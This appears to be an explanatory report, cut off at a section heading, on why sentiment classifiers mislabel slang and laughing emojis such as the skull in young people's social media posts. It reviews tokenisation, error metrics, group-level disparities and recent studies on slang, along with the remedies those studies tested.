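# Sentiment Classifier Errors on Slang and Culturally Specific Emotional Expression in Young People's Social Media Posts

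## How sentiment classifiers label a post and how their errors are counted

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text positive, negative or neutral. An emotion classifier instead names feelings such as joy, anger or fear. Companies run these programs on reviews and comments to learn what customers think, and researchers run them on millions of social media posts to follow the mood of a population. Researchers usually measure the share of posts that express an emotion and compare it with a baseline. For example, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

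A figure like that depends on the program getting most of the labels right, which is hard with young people's posts because they are full of slang. Slang is informal vocabulary that spreads within a group, often a young one, and marks its users as members. It changes fast, and much of it consists of ordinary words with new meanings, such as "sick" for "excellent".

Some young people also write in a dialect, a variety of a language that a community shares, with its own regular grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. African American English is a dialect, and someone can write it without using slang.

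Norms of emotional expression are shared expectations about which feelings people show, how strongly and in what form. An insult can show affection in one group of friends and start a fight in another.

### Word lists

The simplest kind of classifier looks words up in a list. A well-known example is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built for social media. They collected more than 9,000 candidate entries, including words from older lists, emoticons, abbreviations such as "LOL", and slang such as "meh". Ten online workers rated each entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert removed entries that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, which left about 7,500. "Great" has a score of 3.1, "okay" 0.9, "sucks" −1.5 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust for grammar that strengthens or weakens a feeling, and the program calculates one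 overall score for the post. Smirnov and colleagues count a score of 0.05 or more as positive, −0.05 or less as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

Anyone can open a word list and see why a post got its score. But the raters judged each entry out of context, so a word has the same score wherever it appears. *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (Sharma and Sirts, 2024) gives an example from LIWC, another word-list program. The sentence "Rita Madder is freaking great" gets a high anger score because of the surname.

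### From a post to a probability

Most newer classifiers use a transformer, a neural network design that represents each word based on the words around it. BERT, an early and widely copied transformer, is small enough to follow step by step.

The classifier first splits the post into pieces. Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes explain that common words stay whole, while uncommon ones are split into several parts, or in the extreme case into single characters or bytes. BERT's English vocabulary has 30,000 pieces. A newly coined slang word will probably be split.

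Next, the transformer turns each piece into a list of 768 numbers. It recalculates each piece's numbers in twelve layers, each time using all the other pieces in the post, before and after it. The same word therefore gets different numbers in different sentences. *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), illustrates this with the word "die". When researchers plotted BERT's numbers for "die" across many sentences, the singular of "dice", the English verb and the German article fell into separate clusters.

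A transformer can in principle distinguish "sick" in "a sick child" from "sick" in "a sick song" if its training text included both uses. A word list with one score per word cannot. BERT was trained to predict hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, which contain little of the slang teenagers use to praise songs. Its successors were trained on far more text, much of it from the web.

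The last step produces the label. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the final numbers for that marker represent the whole post. A final layer multiplies them by a set of weights to get one raw score for each label. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

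In an invented example, someone posts "this song is sick", and the classifier's final layer gives raw scores of 2.0 for negative, 0.5 for neutral and 1.0 for positive.

- *e* to the power 2.0 is 7.39, *e* to the power 0.5 is 1.65, and *e* to the power 1.0 is 2.72. The sum is 11.76.
- Negative: 7.39 / 11.76 ≈ 63%
- Neutral: 1.65 / 11.76 ≈ 14%
- Positive: 2.72 / 11.76 ≈ 23%

The classifier labels the post negative, so it misclassifies a fan as a complainer. The 63% is calculated from the three scores, which depend on the training examples, and is not the chance that the writer was unhappy. Only the gaps between the scores affect the result (adding 10 to all three would change nothing), so the positive score would have to rise by a little more than 1.0 to change the label to positive.

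### Fine-tuning and prompting

The weights in the final layer come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing transformer on labelled texts. For each training post, the program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the post's label, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that penalty. If the label for "this song is sick" is positive, the penalty is −ln(0.23), about 1.46, and the adjustment makes positive more probable. If the labeller took "sick" literally and marked the post negative, the penalty is only 0.46, and the adjustment makes the wrong label more probable.

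Large language models such as GPT are also transformers, but they can label a post from a prompt, without any fine-tuning for the task. Smirnov and colleagues told each of their models to choose from "negative", "neutral" and "positive" and to answer in a fixed format. For tweets in South African languages, *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) used prompts that also named the topic of the tweets and defined all three labels. These prompts were in English because, in early trials with GPT-4, English prompts did slightly better than prompts in Sepedi or Setswana.

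Whether fine-tuned or prompted models work better varies between studies. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a BERT model for Turkish, beat both older methods and prompted language models on Turkish texts. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work with more mixed results. In some studies a well-prompted large model matched or beat smaller fine-tuned ones, and in others light fine-tuning did better. Results for one language model are also weak evidence of how a much bigger one would perform. Smirnov and colleagues ran only downloadable models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, on their own machines to protect users' privacy, and they leave open how larger models would do.

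### Counting the errors

Scoring a classifier means comparing its labels with reference labels, which are treated as correct. Accuracy is the share of posts where the two agree. It can mislead because it counts all errors equally. Sharma and Sirts tested VADER, which uses a word list, and a version of the transformer RoBERTa trained on Twitter posts. On 200 Reddit posts, VADER got 69% right and RoBERTa 66%. But VADER more often confused positive and negative, while RoBERTa mostly erred by labeling emotional posts neutral. Sharma and Sirts chose RoBERTa because they considered confusing positive and negative the worse mistake.

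The table below sorts 100 invented posts by label to show how the finer measures work. The rows are the reference labels and the columns are the classifier's labels.

| Reference label | Labelled positive | Labelled neutral | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Neutral | 2 | 24 | 4 | 30 |
| Negative | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |

Accuracy is 80%, since 40, 24 and 16 posts have the right label.

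Now suppose that someone uses the classifier to find negative posts. The **false alarm rate** is the share of posts without a feeling that the classifier labels as having it. Papers usually call this the false positive rate, which is confusing because "positive" is also a kind of sentiment. Here 80 posts are not negative and the classifier labels 12 of them negative, so the rate is 15%. The **miss rate** is the share of posts with the feeling that the classifier fails to label as having it. Here the classifier misses 4 of the 20 negative posts, so the rate is 20%. Both rates are calculated the same way for a single emotion such as anger.

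The **F1 score** combines two other numbers. Precision is the share of reported cases that are real (16 of 28, or 57%), and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier reports (16 of 20, or 80%). F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.57 × 0.80 / (0.57 + 0.80) ≈ 0.67

It runs from 0 to 1. Many papers compute it for each label and give the average, which for this table is 0.78.

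None of these measures separates reversed sentiment from missed sentiment, so Smirnov and colleagues use two more. A **valence error** is a positive post labelled negative, or a negative post labelled positive. A **salience error** is a positive or negative post labelled neutral. Each rate leaves the other kind of error out of its denominator, so the two rates do not add up to the total error. Among the 50 positive posts above, the valence error is 8 out of 48 (17%), because the two posts labelled neutral are excluded. The salience error is 2 out of 42 (5%), and the total error is 10 out of 50 (20%). The gap grows with larger errors. In their example, a classifier labels a third of negative posts positive and another third neutral, so both rates are 50% while the total error is about 67%.

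Accuracy is least useful when the thing to be found is rare. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of the 100. Signs of serious distress are also rare in ordinary posts, so a classifier can miss them and still be highly accurate.

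### How a good average hides a bad group

Suppose the same 100 posts come from two groups of writers, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. In each group, the reference labels are 50% positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative. The errors, however, differ between the groups as follows.

| | Group A (80 posts) | Group B (20 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 60% |
| Positive posts labelled negative | 2 of 40 (5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
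| False alarm rate for negative | 5 of 64 (8%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All posts labelled negative | 17 of 80 (21%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The overall accuracy is still 80%, because group B wrote only a fifth of the posts. A chart of the results would show group B as more than twice as negative as group A, although the two groups are equally negative. This is why Jurafsky and Martin recommend that developers publish a classifier's performance for different groups of people.

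### Where the reference labels come from

All of this arithmetic takes the reference labels as given. Somebody had to assign them, and there are broadly three candidates.

The human labels most often come from outside readers, people with no link to the writer or the writer's community. These readers are easy to recruit in large numbers, and the standard benchmarks rely on them. Sometimes one person does all the labeling, as the paper's first author did for the 200 Reddit posts. Outside readers can say how a post strikes a stranger, but they may not know the slang.

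Researchers can instead ask members of the writer's community, called ingroup annotators, to label the post. These annotators know the community's words and habits, so they can usually spot a joke or a boast, but they are still guessing at what the writer felt.

The remaining option is to get labels from the writers themselves. Smirnov and colleagues did this with posts from TalkLife, where people share how they feel and attach a mood tag to each post. They also reanalysed a separate set of short event descriptions, in which outside readers picked a different emotion from the writer's own about a quarter of the time. Writers' labels have a weakness too, because a tag records the writer's mood, which may not show in the words. If someone tags a post "sad" but writes about the bus being late, it seems unfair to count "neutral" as a classifier error.

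The choice of who supplies the reference label can hide an error. If an outside reader mistakes the praise in "this song is sick" for a complaint, the reference label is negative, so the classifier's 63% for negative counts as correct and measured accuracy rises. The mistake shows up only if the label comes from the writer or from someone who talks like the writer.

### What would prove a difference between groups

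A higher false alarm rate for anger in one group does not show that a classifier labels that group's positive posts negative more often than another group's, because the posts wrongly labelled angry may have been neutral. A lower F1 score does not show it either, because the classifier may have labelled the group's happy posts neutral.

Direct evidence requires posts from both groups that their writers, or at least members of their communities, call positive. The researcher then counts how many of those posts the classifier labels negative in each group. The sample must be large enough to give a reliable rate. If the classifier labels six out of ten positive posts from group B negative, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A significance test shows how easily chance alone could produce the observed gap between groups. Smirnov and colleagues used stricter significance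 thresholds because they were making many comparisons at once.

The groups' posts also have to be alike in other respects. If one group writes mostly about exams and the other about football, a gap in the error rates may come from the topic rather than from how either group writes. A test can avoid this problem by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a test by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who gave 200 sentiment analysis systems pairs of sentences that were identical except for a first name, one common among African Americans and the other among European Americans. Most of the systems assigned more negative emotion to the sentences with African American names. This method isolates the effect of the name, but the sentences are artificial and contain no one's own slang, dialect or sense of humour.

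## Slang words whose sentiment differs from their standard meaning

Slang often gives negative words a neutral or positive meaning. In "she's mad talented", "mad" means "very". Someone who writes "I'm dead" under a video is usually laughing, and a "sick" song is an excellent one. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, mention "bad to good" as one of the common ways slang stretches a word's meaning. A classifier that takes such words in their standard sense will make valence errors, mostly by mistaking praise for complaint.

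How much a slang word distorts a post's sentiment score depends on the rest of the post. A classifier that uses a word list scores "mad" as negative and "talented" as positive, so it probably rates the compliment "mad talented" as near neutral. "I'm dead" has no positive word to offset "dead", and the joke it responds to is often in a video or someone else's post, which the classifier never receives.

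### How a classifier gets a slang word wrong

Errors can start before the transformer processes a post, when the classifier splits the text into pieces. Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Slang Representation Methods*, found that BERT splits "lol" into "lo" and "l", neither of which relates to laughing. Words such as "bae" and "snatched" are typically split too. Each piece enters the transformer with numbers that also reflect every other word containing it, and the layers have to build the meaning of "lol" from the combination. That works if the training text contained "lol" very often, but BERT was trained on Wikipedia articles and books, which probably did not.

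Kolla and colleagues added whole slang words to the vocabulary of BERTweet, a BERT-type model trained on about 873 million tweets. The words then stayed whole, but sentiment accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.5%. A likely reason is that a new vocabulary entry starts with untrained values, and each slang word appears in too few sentences to train them.

BERT keeps common words like "sick", "mad" and "dead" whole, so splitting doesn't explain errors on them. These words have two senses, one of which is much more common in the training text. Even in Urban Dictionary, slang terms often appear in other senses. When Denitto and Savoldi (2026) searched it for 118 terms from queer slang in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, 58% of the 3,184 sentences they extracted used the term in an unrelated meaning, such as "bear" for the animal. The imbalance can be far greater in ordinary posts. In *Large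 language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected 5,895 tweets containing "smack", and only 28 were about heroin.

Suppose that 100 of the posts used for fine-tuning contain "sick". In 95 of them the writer is ill or disgusted and the label is negative, and in the other 5 the writer is praising something. A classifier that ignores the surrounding words minimizes its training loss by giving all 100 posts a 95% probability of being negative, so it misclassifies all 5 positive posts. To do better, it has to learn from those five examples that nearby words like "song" and "beats" signal the slang sense.

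Varied spelling makes examples of each form even scarcer. Kolla and colleagues list "wazzzup", "wassup", "wasssssup", "wasup" and "sup" as versions of the same greeting. A model can split each version into different pieces, so what it learns from one does not fully carry over to the others.

BERTweet's training tweets date from 2010 to 2019, so they cannot help with slang that caught on in 2022. An old word with a new sense is a worse problem than a completely new word, such as "rizz" (charm), because the old sense still pushes the score the wrong way. With a completely new word, the rest of the post determines the label.

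### What slang dictionaries added in 2022

Kolla and colleagues measured how much of this problem extra training could fix. They split the tweets of SemEval-2017, a standard sentiment benchmark with human labels, into 32,084 for training and 8,021 for testing. They compared FastText, BERT and BERTweet. FastText represents each word with the same list of numbers in every context, built from the word's letter sequences. The extra training text consisted of usage examples from two websites where users explain slang, with about 4 million from Urban Dictionary and 12,000 from the Online Slang Dictionary.

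| Model | Extra slang text | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | none | 62.0% | 0.710 |
| FastText | Urban Dictionary | 64.4% | 0.636 |
| FastText | both dictionaries | 65.0% | 0.642 |
| BERT | none | 63.2% | 0.558 |
| BERT | Urban Dictionary | 69.6% | 0.648 |
| BERTweet | none | 70.4% | 0.674 |
| BERTweet | both dictionaries | 70.1% | 0.650 |

The sentiment results don't fit very well with the paper's summary that dictionaries help only models like FastText. BERT gained 6.4 points from Urban Dictionary, the largest gain in the table, while FastText's accuracy rose and its F1 score fell. The summary makes more sense across all three tasks in the study, since BERT gained about two points at detecting hate speech and lost about two at detecting offensive language. BERTweet's drop of 0.3 points amounts to 24 tweets, which is noise.

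Training on tweets worked better than training on dictionary entries. Urban Dictionary has around two examples per entry, which is little data for a transformer. When the researchers gave the dictionary-trained BERT the sentence "This place is amazing. It is ..." and asked for the missing word, it produced a full stop, while BERTweet produced "awesome".

They also read the mistakes and sorted the causes into five groups: slang words cut into pieces, posts that consist mostly of links, words with two senses such as "sick" and "woke", variable spelling, and incorrect reference labels. They did not count the errors in each group, and the test tweets were ordinary rather than slang-heavy. The best model's error rate of roughly 30% therefore does not measure how often slang causes errors.

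### What 83% accuracy on Generation Alpha slang means

In a later study focused on slang, *Sentiment Analysis of Slang Language Trends in Generation Alpha on Social Media*, Priccilia and Erin (2025) collected posts from X (formerly Twitter) from January 2022 to August 2024. Each post contained at least one keyword they associate with Generation Alpha, the cohort born from 2010 to 2024. After cleaning, 24,958 posts remained. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a version of BERT with six layers instead of twelve) to label the posts, with accuracies of 82%, 81% and 83% respectively. They conclude that such models handle the generation's slang effectively.

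Those numbers are less impressive than they look because the reference labels came from a majority vote of three older programs, not from people. The programs were VADER, a second library called TextBlob, and a neural classifier called Flair. Priccilia and Erin cite a test on another set of tweets in which the three scored 56%, 55% and 49%. The programs also disagreed widely on the slang posts, with Flair labelling 59% of them negative and TextBlob 22%. Flair can only label a post positive or negative, so a neutral majority requires both VADER and TextBlob. The final set has 8,843 neutral labels but VADER gave only 8,469, so at least 374 of them must come from posts on which all three programs gave different answers.

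The 83% is the share of posts on which DistilBERT matched the result of this vote. VADER scored 84%, higher than any of the transformers, because its own labels were counted in the vote.

The transformers' true accuracy is unknown. DistilBERT disagreed with the vote on 17% of posts. For illustration, if the vote were right as often as VADER was on the other tweets (56%), DistilBERT's accuracy would be between 39%, if every disagreement was a mistake, and 73%, if every one was a correction.

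The labels show signs of the expected errors. "Negative aura" and "low vibrational" rank among the most negative slang terms, which is plausible, but "negative aura" may rank there partly because it contains the word "negative". "Gyatt", an exclamation of admiration at someone's figure, ranks among the most neutral, as expected from programs that have no entry for it. If the vote mislabeled a word, the transformers learned the same error and scored well for repeating it.

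The posts may not be Generation Alpha's either. They were selected by keyword, and the list includes "fire", "tea", "basic", "mood" and "extra", which people of any age use in their ordinary meanings. X requires its users to be at least 13, and the oldest members of the generation were 12 when the collection began and 14 when it ended. Nearly all the writers must therefore have been older than Generation Alpha, unless many children lied about their age. Priccilia and Erin recommend human labels for future work, which would be the first step.

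### Words with a fixed polarity

Prompted language models need no fine-tuning, so they avoid errors from mislabelled fine-tuning data, but they have a related weakness. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes polarity association bias, in which a model associates a word or situation with a feeling and assigns that feeling to a post even when the writer expresses none. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 labelled a post expressing surprise that tomorrow is Monday as negative, on the grounds that the writer was not looking forward to the working week.

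Researchers asked five language models to classify the sentiment of 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments that human labellers had marked neutral. For comparison, they also ran a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the tweet benchmark.

| Model | Neutral tweets labelled positive | Neutral tweets labelled negative | Neutral comments labelled positive | Neutral comments labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
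| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tweets | 14.3% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% | 33.3% | 17.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 21.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6% | 39.1% | 10.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% | 60.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five models, labelled 62% of the neutral tweets and 72% of the neutral Reddit comments as positive or negative. Results varied little across six prompts. Every model leaned towards negative on the Reddit comments, which are more personal and informal, so a chart of that community's mood would have shown considerably more unhappiness than the human labellers found.

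Chen and colleagues then checked whether the errors were associated with particular kinds of words. They counted how many words in each text belonged to categories such as work, family, money or anger, grouped the texts by that count, and correlated the count with each group's error rate. The correlations were moderate to strong for many categories. Grouping tends to inflate correlations because it averages out variation between individual texts, and the researchers note that a correlation does not prove that the words caused the errors.

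The test covers neutral text, not slang. The finding is still relevant because a fixed link between "sick" and complaint would, by the same mechanism, lead a classifier to label a fan's praise as criticism, but the study did not examine this. The models are also old now.

### How newer language models handle slang

Tests from 2026 include much stronger models, but most of these tests don't require a sentiment label. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) notes that many slang benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or translation. A model can define a slang word correctly but misidentify its sense in a post, or identify the sense but mislabel the writer's feeling.

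Language models can define slang well when given context. Denitto and Savoldi asked models to define queer slang, which shares "slay", "tea" and "bae" with youth slang, and checked 50 answers by hand for each model in each condition. Given only the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% right and Llama 4 Scout 64%. Most errors gave the word's everyday meaning or an invented one. When the prompt included an example sentence and said that the term was queer slang, Claude got all 50 right, while Llama got 90% right and the rest partly right. Both models also worked out "lesbotorium" from its sentence after failing when given only the word.

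The perfect score probably overstates performance on raw posts. The prompt labelled the word as slang, which a classifier would otherwise have to detect. People write Urban Dictionary sentences to illustrate a term, so the context is unusually helpful. A check for memorised text also suggested that Claude's training data contained 57 to 62% of these sentences, compared with at most 17% for the open-weight models.

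Choosing between senses without such hints is harder. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested a range of systems on words with both slang and standard senses in *The BD-LSC Dataset*. GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in its prompt, did best overall, but no system scored much above 0.5 on a version of F1 that counts rare senses as heavily as common ones. Rare slang senses caused the low score, as with the five fans among 100 "sick" posts, even though GPT-4o is far bigger than BERT.

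Yet newer models did well on an even more lopsided word in the opioid study. Carpenter and colleagues gave GPT-5 all 5,895 "smack" tweets and asked whether each was about opioids. It found 25 of the 28 that were. It flagged none of the 5,765 that a human labeller had marked as unrelated, but did flag 5 that the labeller was unsure about. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found more of the opioid tweets but raised more false alarms. Heroin and hitting people are easy to tell apart by topic. It can be harder to tell whether a "sick" performance was brilliant or revolting, since either kind of post would be about the same performance.

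The same team tested how models handle slang newer than their training data. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others that used the same ambiguous slang words, and replaced each of those words with the name of a Pokémon character. Accuracy fell from between 90% and 100% on the original tweets to an average of 78%. The models almost never mislabeled other tweets as being about opioids (precision was 0.98), but they found only 59% of the opioid tweets. A Pokémon name already has a meaning, so the test is more like an old word taking on a new sense than a newly coined word. The equivalent in sentiment classification would be a model that misses praise expressed in new slang much more often than it mislabels other posts as praise.

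The human labels in that study were not perfect. One tweet mentioned "actavis", the name of a company that used to make codeine cough syrup. All four models marked the tweet as opioid-related and the labeller did not. When the researchers reviewed it, they decided that the models were probably right.

The closest thing to a sentiment test is *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 211 students, with an average age of about 19, and four models rated the same sentences on a ten-point scale for 40 qualities, such as how positive, concerning or sarcastic each one was. The sentences included Gen Z slang like "This food is gas", meaning it is delicious. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at roughly 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the type of sentence, while the correlations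 for Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, often fell below 0.4 on slang, jokes and sarcasm.

The researchers also compared which sentences each group treated as similar. They treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a point in space and measured the distance between every pair of points. The distances from two halves of the student group matched closely. The models' distances matched the students' less well, particularly for idioms and slang, and replacing Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) with Gemma 3 (27 billion) or Gemma 4 (31 billion) barely helped. These results are suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only 20 normal slang sentences and there is no count of how often praise was rated as negative.

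Low scores for producing slang matter less for a sentiment classifier, which needs to recognize the concept behind a slang word but never has to produce the word. In *Far Out* (2026), language models reached at most 13% accuracy when they had to supply the missing Australian or Indian slang term in a sentence. They tended to fill the gap with a literal or generic word, but according to the paper's analysis, they had linked the slang to the right concept.

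Even a correct definition isn't always enough to label a phrase's sentiment, because some phrases can be praise or mockery depending on context. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions and tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on them, alongside 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. In one of their gaming examples, "let him cook" expresses admiration for a streamer who is about to win a tournament, while in another it mocks a player who thinks he can win a one-on-one match. "You ate that up" is praise under someone's drawings. Under a selfie, with "ig" ("I guess") and a skull emoji added, it is an insult, and the person who posted the selfie deleted it.

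Mehta and Giunchiglia report significant gaps in the AI systems' comprehension, and their concern is harassment that passes for praise. A classifier that always treated "ate that up" as positive would no longer mistake praise containing the phrase for hostility, but it would misread harassment that uses the phrase as praise.

Recent large models have closed much of the gap for established slang when the post contains a clue to the sense, but they are weaker on rare or new senses. None of these teams used young readers' labels as the reference to measure how often a 2026 model labels admiring slang negative, and the labs have since released stronger models. The old explanation, that the word was missing from the model's training data, fits BERT much better than it fits GPT-5 or Claude.

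### Dictionaries, rewriting and retraining

The easiest remedy is to add slang to a word list, which works for words with only one meaning. Listing "sick" as positive corrects the errors on posts that use it as praise but misclassifies posts about illness. In the "smack" tweets, a list that treats every use as a reference to heroin is right 28 times in 5,895, or about 0.5% of the time.

Word lists also go out of date, and finding the new entries is a problem in itself. Counting frequent words that are missing from a standard dictionary turns up "lol", but it cannot turn up "sick" or "early", which were in the dictionary all along. Thelwall (2021), in *This! Identifying New Sentiment Slang through Orthographic Pleonasm Online*, found a clever way round this. People stretch words when they feel strongly ("lushhhh"), so words with many stretched spellings are likely to carry feeling, whether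 or not they are new to the dictionary. The method has four steps:

1. Collect all the words from a large set of recent posts, without correcting any spelling.
2. Delete repeated letters until a dictionary word appears or no doubled letters remain, so that "lushhhh" becomes "lush".
3. Count the different spellings of each shortened word and rank the words by that count.
4. Read the top words in their original sentences and pick out the new sentiment slang by hand.

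Thelwall analysed millions of YouTube comments on the videos of 223 British female lifestyle influencers, keeping at most one comment per person per month so that a few enthusiasts could not dominate. "Slay" had 155 spellings, "dying" 123 and "early" 196. Of the top 100 words, 36 were familiar sentiment terms, such as "love" and laughter spelled at various lengths, and 11 were new sentiment slang. "Sick", "bomb" and "lit" ranked between 101 and 300.

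An 11% yield is reasonable for an afternoon's reading, but the method has clear limits. It rests on one person's judgement and one corpus, mostly the language of young British women. Thelwall did not measure how much slang it missed or test whether the new entries made any classifier more accurate. "Slay", "goals" and "yas" had already gone out of fashion by the end of 2020, so he suggests repeating the check about once a year. The output is also still a word list, which does not distinguish "early" as a term of approval, as it was used in these comments, from "early" as the opposite of "late".

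Rewriting slang into standard English before classification could help more, since a classifier is unlikely to mislabel "this song is excellent." But the rewriting program must first decide which meaning of "sick" the writer intended, which was the difficult part. Rewriting may also remove emphasis, such as the extra letters in "slayyyy" that show how strongly the writer feels. Priccilia and Erin's cleaning sequence includes expanding acronyms and slang, but they report no run without that step, so the gain is unknown.

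*Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides 836 film subtitles that contain slang, each with a plain paraphrase of the slang term, such as "excellent" for "blazing". A fair and easy test would be to run a sentiment classifier on each subtitle with the slang term and again with the paraphrase, then count how often the label changes.

Sun and colleagues also used their subtitles to measure how much fine-tuning helps a model detect whether a sentence contains slang. GPT-4 without fine-tuning reached an F1 score of 0.844, about the same as a fine-tuned RoBERTa at 0.842. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.840 to 0.901. The gain came from recall, which rose from 81% to 97%, while precision fell by about three points.

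Three people labeled every sentence. At least two of them agreed on the exact slang term in only 30% of the 7,488 sentences that contained slang.

The best evidence that retraining improves sentiment classification is still the 2022 comparison, in which BERTweet, trained on 873 million tweets, beat BERT by 7.2 points. But BERTweet's accuracy fell when Kolla and colleagues retrained it on a collection of slang tweets, and longer retraining on the slang dictionaries damaged what it had learned before. The gains may also be limited to the platform the training posts came from. The RoBERTa model that Chen and colleagues used, fine-tuned on tweets, mislabelled 27% of neutral tweets and 57% of neutral Reddit comments.

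Training a classifier on slang written by a language model would give it too few examples of existing words used with new meanings, such as "sick", which are the words that flip a sentiment label. Wu and Sun compared slang from GPT-4o and Llama 3 with entries in the Online Slang Dictionary. The models heavily favoured invented words, whereas people reuse existing words about as readily as they coin new ones. GPT-4o's slang also covered more positive topics, with plenty about energy and excitement and much less about sex and swearing.

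The remaining option is to supply the slang meaning when the model labels a post. Denitto and Savoldi's increase from 70% to 100% came from a longer prompt, without retraining. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) applies the idea to Reddit. Its prompt contains a comment, a candidate slang term and the term's glossary definition, and the model decides whether the comment uses the term in that sense. The glossary has to be kept current, and a yearly run of Thelwall's method would work well for this.

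Cost is the bigger obstacle. Carpenter and colleagues ran only GPT-4 on their 57,052 tweets containing "lean" because the full comparison would have been too large. GPT-4's content filter also prevented it from labeling 267 of the "smack" tweets. The Reddit project had about 100 million comments to process, so its researchers considered only small open models and chose Gemma 4 E4B. Anyone tracking the mood of a whole platform faces the same cost problem and will probably have to use a weaker model than the ones that did so well on "smack".

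## Skull and crying-face emojis used for laughter

The Unicode Consortium, the standards body that gives emoji their English names, calls 💀 "skull" and 😭 "loudly crying face". Many young people, however, add either one to a post about something that made them laugh. The skull means dying of laughter, much like the phrase "I'm dead", and the crying face means laughing to the point of tears. A classifier that relies on the emoji's names will label jokes negative, which is a valence error.

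### How the skull changed its meaning

Researchers can follow an emoji's meaning almost from the start because, unlike most words, every emoji has a known release date. Emojis became widely available outside Japan in October 2011, when Apple added them to the iPhone's software. *Semantic Journeys* (Robertson, Liza and colleagues, 2021) traced 348 of them through English tweets from 2012 to 2018.

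Their method assumes that words with similar meanings appear in similar sentences. For each month of tweets, a program had turned every word and emoji into a list of numbers, so that those used in similar surroundings ended up close together. The researchers measured how close the emoji was to its nearest words (up to 25, excluding hashtags and other emojis) in its first month, then did the same for each later month and compared the results with the first month's.

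Here is an invented example with only three words. In the first month, the skull's closeness to "zombie", "corpse" and "lmao" is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. Two years later it is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

0.27 / (0.93 × 0.73) ≈ 0.40

An emoji whose neighbours had not changed would score 1, so 0.40 is a big shift.

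In the real data, the words nearest to the skull emoji in 2012 were "zombie", "corpse", "bury", "undead" and "murder". Versions of "lmao" appeared alongside them in 2013, and by 2014 terms like "lmao" had replaced all of them.

This is good evidence that the skull's main use on Twitter changed quickly. It is weaker evidence about young people, because the tweets didn't include their writers' ages. The method also gives each emoji a single position per month, so it captures the dominant use and hides less common ones. Some people presumably kept posting skulls at Halloween or about an actual death.

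### Drift

A classifier's training text stops at some date, but people keep changing how they write. Researchers call the growing mismatch drift. A classifier trained on tweets from early 2012 would have learned to associate the skull emoji with death, and by 2014 the same classifier would have misread most skulls because people were using them for laughter.

Robertson and colleagues found that the large majority of emojis kept fairly stable meanings and that a small group accounted for most of the change. Some in that group, including the frog and the maple leaf, changed more than once, so a single update would not be enough for them. The frog's nearest words were "lizard" and "bunny" at first. In 2014 they were "kermit" and "none", from a meme with the caption "but that's none of my business". From 2015 they were mostly abusive, and by 2017 the frog was moving back towards the 2014 meme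 and gaining a new sense related to gossip. The maple leaf goes with "autumn" and "pumpkin" from August to November and with "weed" and "stoner" for the rest of the year.

The skull has meant laughter for long enough that any model trained on plenty of tweets from after 2014 has had many examples of that use. Drift matters more for emojis that are newer than the model.

Zhou, Lu and Ai (2024), in *From Adoption to Adaption*, took a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets from before August 2019, fine-tuned it on sentiment labels for tweets from 2020, and ran it on tweets from 2022 that contained one of eight emojis released in 2020. Replacing each new emoji with three older ones that people use in similar tweets raised accuracy for seven of the eight, in one case from 49% to 64%, without retraining. When they repeated the test with a model trained on tweets up to December 2022, the average gain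 shrank or turned into a loss. That model's training data already included the new emojis, so replacing them only removed information.

### When the classifier receives the emoji's name

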